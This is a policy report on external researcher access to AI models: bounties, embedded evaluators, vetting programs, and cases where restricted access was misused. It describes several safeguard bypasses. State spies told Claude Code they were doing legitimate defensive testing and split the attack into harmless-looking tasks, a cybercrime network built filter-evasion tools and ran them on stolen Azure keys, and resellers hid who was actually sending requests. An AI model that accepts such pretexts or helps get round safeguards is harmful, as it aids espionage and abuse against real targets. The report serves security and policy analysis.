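In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who counted as a good-faith researcher under their security policies. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to involve an independent body. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own traceable keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could leave access as it was but offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with outside reviewers.

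There was some evidence of the problem, but not much. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They described only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. In that case, Midjourney repeatedly cut off an artist's access, without warning or explanation, while the artist was investigating whether its image model copied existing work. Replacing accounts could cost hundreds of dollars.

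Longpre et al. based their account of deterred researchers on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They warned that researchers might stay out of trouble by choosing milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone who had been scared off entirely. The sample also consisted of people who would benefit from a safe harbor, and Longpre et al. described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The paper therefore shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were or how much research they prevented.

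### What companies have adopted

OpenAI is the best-documented adopter. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it widened its existing safe harbor for security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The scope remained somewhat ambiguous, and the word "academic" may exclude someone like the artist, who had no university affiliation.

A few months later, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that few had adequate appeals processes. They also found that the existing safe harbors might not be enough to stop legal risk from deterring research. It is unclear how many companies have strengthened their promises since then.

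Companies have since given some of the same protections to people they invite. Transluce, for example, can take a dispute over access or redactions past OpenAI's executives to the board committee. This process resembles the independent review in the proposal, but it isn't open to a researcher whom OpenAI suspends for testing the public version of ChatGPT.

### Bounties, access programs and embedded evaluators

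A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for the flaws they report. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards consistently across many topics. Participants tested an unreleased safeguard system. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 and narrowed the scope to weapons of mass destruction, dropping hacking.

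Both rounds were invite-only, including the follow-up that started in May 2025, although Anthropic had planned in 2024 to open the program more widely later. Anthropic said it restricted access so that it could give participants timely feedback. That is a reason to limit the number of participants, but not a reason for Anthropic to choose them all itself.

These bounties pay people only for finding cases where a model complies with harmful requests. A content moderator who proved that a classifier blocks thousands of legitimate requests would earn nothing, although overblocking is also a flaw in the safeguards.

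In a *researcher access program*, people apply to study a model for their own projects. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited applications to test the company's next models before release, with a deadline of January 10, 2025. OpenAI sought new safety tests and controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Other programs give researchers credits to use released models, since the cost can otherwise keep out those with little funding.

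*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

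A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

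| | Anthropic's bounties | OpenAI's early access program | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks in a few high-risk subjects | New safety tests and demonstrations | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Pay | Up to $15,000, later $25,000 | None announced | None for its November report, apart from free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
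| Publication | No terms announced | No terms announced | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Transluce publishes, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Who chooses | Anthropic, by invitation | OpenAI, from applicants | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |

Working unpaid protects an evaluator's independence, but only organizations with other funding can afford it. Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially. Yet *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier article reporting that Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which became its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture also sends staff to Anthropic's training academy for engineers. These business ties give Faculty a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

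### Who controls the report

Publication rights have been the hardest part to negotiate. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. According to Stan, the ideas discussed included having company staff watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

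Anthropic gave METR better terms in October. Anthropic can't veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under terms that gave Anthropic broader redaction rights. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The work began on August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the parties may have agreed on these terms before the narrower ones.

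A committee of British MPs then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. That seems reasonable, since a copy that stays confidential wouldn't help a competitor.

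OpenAI's terms cover conversations as well as documents, so Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs don't show the gap and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo must leave it out, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having rumors published, but it also lets the company block staff disclosures that Apollo can't establish independently.

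Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also describes the access in its own pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the six weeks and will publish which requests OpenAI turned down.

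### Terrorism, child safety and mental health

Much less is public about agreements with the specialists who know the most about the material in this field. Companies consult some of them, including Heath, who compared the laboratories' risk frameworks on terrorism and advises both OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither company appears to have published terms for such work as detailed as Transluce's, so outsiders can't tell whether a terrorism expert or a psychologist is allowed to report that a model failed.

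The public programs mostly cover other subjects. Anthropic's bounties cover weapons, and in 2024 they also covered hacking. SecureBio, another of its evaluators, specializes in biological risks. Transluce researches child safety, but its OpenAI pilot is about tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

The bounty format also suits these fields poorly. A psychologist might find that a chatbot responds badly when a user hints at suicide over several days. That could be a serious failure, but it isn't a universal jailbreak, because the psychologist never tried to get past a safeguard. An extremism researcher who finds that a model writes recruitment posts in one language but not in others has the same problem. Both can do this work on the public version of a model, so they mainly need a promise that the company won't close their accounts or stop them from publishing.

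Child-safety testers also need protection from prosecution, such as the statutory defence Britain has legislated for.

### Friendly researchers and attackers in disguise

In every arrangement in the table, the company being tested chooses the testers. Critics think this favors researchers who are unlikely to embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. Harrington and Vermeulen, who interviewed outside researchers, concluded that companies can favor work that matches their priorities or threatens their business less.

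METR has faced a more personal version of the charge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Goodfire's position is awkward too. According to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

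However, there is decent evidence that the chosen evaluators are honest about their limits. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and Transluce announced the weaknesses of its own deal before starting work. This doesn't settle whether the companies passed over harsher critics, because outsiders don't have a list of the applicants they rejected. Favoritism could also affect the choice of subject, since even an honest evaluator who examines only deception won't find problems in how a model treats suicidal teenagers.

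The usual objection to open enrollment is that anyone caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher, and the company would have to leave the account open while it investigated. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did rather than who they said they were. Someone who hid a flaw or used it to cause harm would have broken the rules and would lose the protection.

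That answer works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts. A court can examine someone's conduct afterward, and the threat of a civil suit probably does little to stop a terrorist or an anonymous criminal anyway. But by the time anyone reviews an account, a model may already have given an attacker dangerous instructions. A blanket exemption from monitoring for self-declared researchers would therefore be a mistake.

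An appeal after suspension is much safer. As an invented example, suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for attacking its safeguards, and 50 of them belong to researchers. All 50 appeal, along with 100 attackers pretending to be researchers. If reviewers judge 90% of each group correctly, they restore 45 researchers and 10 attackers. Those 10 attackers would regain only the public model with its safeguards on, which they could probably have reached anyway by opening another account.

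The argument that attackers could pose as researchers is much stronger for unreleased models and systems with weaker safeguards, where admitting one wrong person could do real damage. Attackers also target careful organizations. In March 2026, they stole one of METR's access keys to public models and used a substantial amount of credit, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. If dozens of universities held keys to unreleased models, attackers would have many more to steal.

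The danger of open enrollment justifies limiting the most sensitive access to a small group of evaluators, but it doesn't justify refusing to protect people who test the public product. It also doesn't require the company to choose the evaluators itself. An outside body could screen them just as strictly and choose at least some of them, including a few the company would rather not invite.

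## How restricted access has been misused

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at hacking. People Anthropic hadn't approved started using it the same day, with help from an employee of a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. Companies have to trust outside testers like this contractor with restricted models.

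Access can also reach the wrong people when attackers steal a customer's key or a customer resells an account. Some attackers, without special access, tell an ordinary model that they are professionals.

### The contractor and the Discord group

The unapproved users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, that collects information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for the contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the users knew about Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup.

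The employee had presumably passed whatever checks the job required, but the rest of the group had passed none. A guessed address shouldn't be enough to gain access, because a well-designed system checks whether the person signing in may use that model. Either the employee's credentials already covered Mythos Preview or the system didn't check, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained which.

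The group used the model for about two weeks before Bloomberg first reported the access on April 21. Members said they had been building simple websites, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access but little evidence of how they had spent the two weeks.

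Anthropic seems to have learned of the group's access from the press. The group reportedly still had access when the story came out, and Anthropic would surely have cut it off if it had known. Monitoring for dangerous requests is unlikely to catch someone building a website, but a check for unfamiliar devices or locations might have caught the group.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. VKTR noted that the company hadn't yet confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings since. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reported no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models. This fits the group's story but doesn't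 resolve the questions about the contractor.

Tighter technical controls would probably have helped. Anthropic could have limited the contractor's credentials to the models it was evaluating, and accepted them only from registered devices or internet addresses, as OpenAI does for API access to GPT-6 Cyber. But an insider could still enter a friend's prompts on an approved computer, and Anthropic would depend on the contractor to prevent that by supervising its staff. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

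### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' Azure keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had taken the keys from public websites, where customers had left them exposed.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups within Storm-2139, the company's name for the network behind the thefts. Creators wrote tools to get around the safeguards, providers adapted the tools and sold access, and users made the images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. An email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a service with over 3,500 users, but some of the people writing to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame one another, so the number may be wrong.

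Microsoft had checked its customers, but the thieves avoided that check by using the customers' keys. If a customer had approval to turn the content filters off, a thief with the right key might have had unfiltered access too. Microsoft didn't say in its announcement whether this had happened. The network's reliance on special tools suggests that the filters were on for most of the stolen accounts.

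Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website that the network depended on. Two months later, Microsoft named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members of the network started accusing one another online, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers.

The lawsuit clearly disrupted the group, but it came more than four months after Microsoft noticed the thefts. Microsoft presents it as a powerful deterrent, but online arguments among the group's members are weak evidence that it deterred other thieves. Customers could have limited the damage much earlier by keeping keys out of public files, restricting which addresses could use them and capping the spending on each key.

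### Stolen logins

Attackers can use malware to steal access even from people who keep their keys private. An *infostealer* is a program that copies passwords, keys and *session tokens*, which keep users signed in. Someone who loads a stolen session token on another computer may be able to continue the session without a password or a second login step, because the real user has already logged in.

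Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a collection of stolen data that criminals released for free on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries.

| Provider | Stolen session tokens | Unexpired on August 2 | Computers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
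| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens of another kind, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 API keys for AI services that still worked.

Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens. This is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, including those of people who only read their email. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so their tokens are weak evidence of AI use. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the computers. Some unexpired tokens would also not work, for example because the provider had already logged the user out.

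Even so, a single stolen credential can do a lot of damage. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he hadn't authorized. Anthropic's September review includes worse cases. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

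An attacker using a verified security firm's key would blend in even more easily, because the firm's staff routinely write exploits and the provider has approved the firm to make unusual requests. If the provider did notice the misuse, it might at first blame the firm.

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. A newer method ties each session to one device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. Malware on the victim's computer might still be able to use the session there.

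### Resold accounts

Poison Claude, a small reselling service, sold access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators said they pooled accounts with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and routed each buyer's prompts through one of these accounts. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency. Okta found the service through advertisements, and a page the operators had left open by mistake showed 881 users.

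The buyers never faced Amazon's or Anthropic's checks, which applied only to whoever opened the accounts. Many people use such services to save money. Others live in China, where the leading American models are often unavailable, and use services that sellers call "relay stations."

Buyers also take risks, because the reseller can read their prompts and may not supply the model they paid for. Anthropic describes one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

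Resale also makes it hard for a provider to judge who is asking. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the project aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the request. The project may have been entirely legitimate, but Anthropic was dealing with the reseller and had no direct way to check the scientist's laboratory or purpose.

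A second platform served dozens of life scientists, some connected to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the requests. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after its biology classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers also arranged for another company's model to answer questions Claude would refuse.

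In this case, zero data retention protected a middleman. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026), keeps automated monitoring running. It could help with similar cases if companies that pass on other people's requests had to use it.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie. By September, it could also demand identification from accounts that showed signs of being resold or used from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed the check. This makes reselling more expensive, since the seller may need a new identity for each banned account. It doesn't stop a seller who uses a real passport and hasn't been caught yet.

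Criminals have also used other people's identities. One Russian-speaking actor in Anthropic's review lured people to fake verification pages for other online services. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the approved session.

Okta would rather make fake accounts harder to create in bulk. It recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from 251 internet addresses, over a period it reports as one month in one place and three years in another. Okta recommends requiring passkeys at sign-up and hasn't yet seen a fraud campaign that used them. That is mildly encouraging, but Okta sells passkey products, and fraudsters have little reason to try using passkeys while so many services accept an email address.

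### Spies who said they were security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

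Claude's training should have made it refuse to help with the espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic's shorter account says they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both accounts, the operators only stated a purpose, and Anthropic mentions no check of their identity or employer.

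The group also divided the attacks into small tasks that looked routine on their own, so the case doesn't show how much the false story contributed. Tech Against Terrorism's results on users who claim to be researchers leave a similar doubt.

Anthropic caught the group by how it used Claude. The attack lasted long enough to be detected, and at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, and later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

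Checking the operators' employer would have made the lie harder to maintain, but a government can afford to set up a real company with a website and staff. Requiring proof of permission from each target would have been a much better test, since about 30 organizations in several countries would have had to agree to an attack. Anthropic's Red Team tier doesn't require outside testing firms to provide this proof for every target, so a front company with a single genuine client might be approved.

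Some attackers wouldn't need to lie about their experience. One of the extortionists in the September review claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, they had the kind of record that helps an independent researcher get into Anthropic's verification program. A bounty shows that someone can find a flaw and has reported at least one, but it is only weak evidence of how they handle the other flaws they find.

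### Have verified users misused their access?

None of these cases clearly involves someone who passed a check to get access with weaker safeguards and then used that access to cause harm. The case of the contractor's employee comes closest, but that person's group reportedly did nothing dangerous.

Anthropic's September review is somewhat reassuring because only one case of misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. That case was illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic also describes a criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, none of which worked. Anthropic reports that groups are trying to reach restricted models through evaluators and trusted access programs.

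But we can learn little about the Cyber Verification Program from the lack of Mythos cases, because the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models until October. Attackers in the review used both. Anthropic doesn't appear to identify any of them as a program member, but a company can describe a banned account without mentioning whether its owner was verified, so some of them could have been members.

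The count also depends on what Anthropic defines as misuse. The Discord group used Mythos Preview without permission during the months the review covers, but Anthropic counted no misuse of Mythos, presumably because it left out unauthorized use that seemed harmless. For the same reason, it might not count a verified user lending a colleague their login.

OpenAI's announcements also give no count of misuse by approved users. Possibly neither company has published a confirmed case, but this is hard to establish and would prove little.

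Suppose a program has 1,000 verified users and no known misuse. If the provider caught and published every case, the true share of users who misuse their access could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If it caught and published only one case in ten, the share could be as high as about 3%. The invented example at the start of the report required a share below about 0.2%, and 1,000 users are too few to establish that, even if the provider caught and published every case.

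Attackers also have easier options than applying for verified access. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. As long as stolen keys and relay accounts are cheap, most misuse will probably show up on ordinary accounts, however well verification programs reject attackers.

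The five biology cases that Anthropic published in September are a better guide to what verification would have to catch. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they meant harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged to be of limited help. None of the five appears to have gone through a verification program, and several hid their location or used a reseller.

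Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users. The cases support restricting general access, since a classifier can't detect a user's reason for redesigning a toxin, but they are weaker evidence that verification can detect it. Some of these scientists worked on state-supported research, and at least one had the backing of a credible institution, so a program would have to judge the institution and the project as well as the applicant.

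## Does access based on identity stay safe as it grows?

A provider can study a few hundred applicants closely, but not a hundred thousand. Whether an arrangement stays safe as it grows also depends on what happens after admission, so the table below compares each arrangement's entry check, its records, and how access ends.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers, telecoms companies and other important defenders a version of Gemini for cybersecurity, along with CodeMender, an agent that helps fix software flaws. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for a tier that lets vetted organizations use the company's general models for biology.

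| Arrangement | Evidence required | Who decides | What it unlocks | Records | Who is left out | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure modified guardrails | Commercial status, then intended use | Microsoft | Filters partly or fully off | Abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft approves a change | Customers with no account team or eligible program | After confirmed abuse |
| OpenAI Daybreak | ID and a hardware key for individuals, a business review for organizations | OpenAI, with Persona | Reduced refusals, plus cyber models at the Red tier | Zero data retention only by separate arrangement | Individuals (from Red), some regions | At OpenAI's discretion, or when an individual's security setup lapses |
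| OpenAI biology access | Organization, research purpose, controls on insiders | OpenAI | General models for approved biology work | Customer oversees use and reports misuse within 24 hours | People without an organization | At OpenAI's discretion, without a refund |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | ID or business check, security work, account security | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Looser cyber safeguards | Data retention, with some exemptions | Individuals (from the upper two tiers) | At Anthropic's discretion |
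| Google Fairwind | Security history and ethical record | Google | Gemini for cyber, CodeMender | Customer tracks employees' access and use | Individuals | Not specified |
| Jihadology login | Email domain or a written reason | The site | Terrorist videos and texts | Registration details | Nobody formally, but unlisted domains need manual approval | No later check published |
| EU vetted researchers | Seven conditions, from affiliation to data protection | National regulator | Platform data for one project | Each user's activity, in secure environments | Freelancers, most journalists | On a fixed date, or if conditions lapse |
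| UK authorised testers | Not yet set | Ministers | A defence to listed offences | Not yet set | Everybody so far | Ministers may suspend or withdraw it |
| Embedded evaluators | Varies, though Anthropic requires financial independence | The AI company | Internal models and documents | Varies | Anyone the company doesn't choose | Usually after an agreed period |

### Programs for cybersecurity and biology

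In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had access programs for verified users in cybersecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had them for biology. OpenAI also checked clinicians' licenses, but the published benefits didn't include fewer refusals. None of these programs covered extremism research or content moderation. Providers may have had private arrangements with universities or moderation companies, but researchers couldn't apply for unannounced ones.

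Even people who want AI companies to take terrorism more seriously have mostly asked for measures other than identity-based access. Heath recommends regular red-team exercises, a shared channel for intelligence on terrorists' use of AI, and permanent government staff to work on the problem. Outside experts would take part in the exercises, but none of these measures would give access to a historian who needs a sermon translated.

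Moderation companies with the right commercial status can ask Microsoft for looser filters, but Bell's startup didn't have that status. Microsoft's *Limited access* adds that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring.

The gap matters less for moderators than it seems. Labeling a post does almost nothing to help someone cause harm, so a provider could let everyone do it, and moderators can already download models made for the job. The same is true of most translation for extremism researchers. Verification would help more with tasks that produce new material, such as writing a few hundred fake recruitment posts to train a detector. A provider has good reason to refuse that request unless it comes from a known laboratory.

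### A hundred thousand applicants

The figures in this example are invented, because the providers haven't published real ones.

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them are malicious. Screening stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones. The program then admits 5 malicious users and 94,905 legitimate ones, and turns away 4,995 legitimate applicants. If attackers take over 0.2% of the admitted accounts each year, they get about 190 accounts a year, 38 times the number held by malicious applicants who passed screening.

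That makes about 195 misused accounts, or 0.21% of the total. In the invented example at the start of the report, a provider should answer only if fewer than about 0.2% of people asking would misuse the answer. This program narrowly fails that test despite excellent screening. Without the takeovers, the share would be about 0.005% and the program would pass easily.

More generally, let N be the number of applicants and m the share who are malicious. Let s be the share of malicious applicants that screening stops, f the share of legitimate ones it wrongly rejects, and t the share of accounts that attackers take over in a year. Then

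misused accounts per year ≈ Nm(1 − s) + tN(1 − m)(1 − f)

The first term counts the liars who got in, and the second counts legitimate users who lost their accounts. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Change to the example | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate accounts taken over per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 190 |
| Screening stops only half of the malicious applicants | 50 | 190 |
| 5,000 applicants are malicious instead of 100 | 250 | 181 |
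| Attackers take over 0.005% of accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Ten times as many applicants, with the same rates | 50 | 1,898 |

Liars who gain access outnumber takeovers when m(1 − s) is greater than t(1 − m)(1 − f). With the original rates, that happens once malicious people make up about 3.7% of applicants. This could plausibly happen in a small program for the most dangerous capabilities, which might attract spies with front companies but few casual applicants. Strict vetting therefore makes more sense for Anthropic's Specialized tier than for its Defense tier.

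In the original example, screening keeps out 95 attackers but wrongly rejects 4,995 people, or about 53 for each attacker. Halving the rate of account takeovers would also prevent about 95 misuses, without rejecting anybody. Screening is still useful because if a provider stopped checking, attackers would find out and far more than 100 would apply. Account security also has drawbacks, since members have to buy hardware keys and a few will lock themselves out permanently.

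Counting accounts also exaggerates the danger of takeovers, because a liar may keep an account all year while the victim of a theft may notice within days. Five liars who keep their accounts all year have 1,825 days of access in total. If a thief holds each stolen account for a week, 190 thefts add up to 1,330 days. If each theft lasts three weeks, as one in Anthropic's September review did, they add up to 3,990. The two totals are equal when each theft lasts a little under ten days. Noticing thefts quickly can therefore matter as much to a provider as preventing them.

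### What changes when a program grows

If all the rates stay the same, a program ten times larger has ten times as many misused accounts, but they make up the same share of all accounts. The benefits could grow tenfold too, so size alone wouldn't make the program a bad idea. But the rates will probably change as the program grows.

A provider will probably admit the people it knows best first. Suppose 0.01% of its first 10,000 users would misuse their access, and 0.3% of the next 10,000 would. The average is 0.155%, which is under the 0.2% limit even though the second group is over it. The provider should therefore judge each expansion by the misuse rate it expects among the people it adds, because the overall average can stay under the limit long after the rate among new users has passed it.

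Organizations also bring in more logins than the provider checks. An organization in Anthropic's Red Team tier can have 75 users. If each login had a 0.2% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 14%. Single sign-on and managed devices should make the real figure lower, but one careless employee can still let an intruder in.

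For the worst harms, the number of users matters even if the share of bad ones is tiny. If each user of a biology model had a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% a year with 1,000 users and 63% with 100,000. A provider could reasonably accept a 1% risk for some enormous benefit, but hardly a 63% risk. If a few hundred laboratories can do most of the useful research, this is an argument for limiting access to them.

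Providers can also reduce the number of people who need to apply. In September, Anthropic began letting its public model, Fable 5.1, look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so people who only needed to find flaws in their own code no longer had a reason to verify their identity. Anthropic expected this and other changes to make its cyber safeguards interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session.

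### The case for giving defenders more

The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* argues in detail for treating users differently in cybersecurity, a policy it calls *differential access*. It reasons that refusing everyone doesn't keep dangerous capabilities from attackers for long. They can use open models that are slightly behind the best ones, steal a better model or, if they work for a government, build their own. Defenders who obey the rules, meanwhile, have nothing comparable. By this reasoning, a developer should ask both who could abuse a capability and who could defend themselves with it.

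The paper recommends wide access to low-risk capabilities, controlled access to riskier ones, and a ban on the most dangerous, with a few exceptions. It proposes judging defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much other people depend on them. A company with good security whose software runs on millions of computers does well on both measures, while a small business with poor security does badly on both and gets little direct access.

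It is harder to decide whether a rural hospital should have access, because patients depend on it but it may have only one overworked IT administrator. One of the paper's schemes would suit it well, in which the operator of a very powerful model would limit access to a handful of people, who would use the model to test other organizations' defenses. More hospitals could then benefit without adding accounts for attackers to steal. Anthropic's rule for managed services, under which customers receive finished work but never prompt the model, has a similar effect.

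The argument is weaker outside cybersecurity. It depends on attackers soon getting the same capability elsewhere, and on defenders being able to use it first to fix what attackers would exploit. Neither condition is as clearly met for a dangerous virus, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Extremism researchers and recruiters also aren't competing to use a capability first in the same way.

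In their plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues give access review the more limited role of reducing the number of openings an attacker can try. Other safeguards have to protect the openings that remain. They also want red teams to attack the safeguards with extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because real attackers may put in more effort than the testers.

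A provider could test its admissions process the same way. It could hire people to submit 100 applications with convincing front companies, altered documents and real but irrelevant credentials, then count how many got in to get a rough estimate of s. Another team could try to take over volunteers' accounts.

Companies that make DNA to order offer a precedent. US government guidance first issued in 2010, and voluntary at the time, recommended that they check both the customer and the ordered sequence, and look more closely if either raised concern. A student ordering a harmless gene has to explain little, but a customer whose order matches part of a dangerous virus has to show what it is for. Adjusting the depth of the check to the request is more sensible than vetting every customer to the highest standard.

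AI providers could copy this by asking for verification only when a request involves restricted content. But a DNA company can hold an order for a few days while it calls a university, whereas people expect a chatbot to answer in seconds. A DNA sequence is also easier to compare with a list of known dangers than a paragraph of English. Both systems have trouble with customers who split a dangerous request or order into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese spies did with Claude Code.

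### Who gets turned away

In the example, 5% of legitimate applicants are wrongly rejected, but those rejections wouldn't be spread evenly. Suppose 10,000 of the 99,900 legitimate applicants work alone or at institutions the provider has never heard of, and screening rejects 30% of them. An overall rate of 5% would then mean that only 2.2% of everyone else is rejected. A provider that looked only at the average might think its process was fair.

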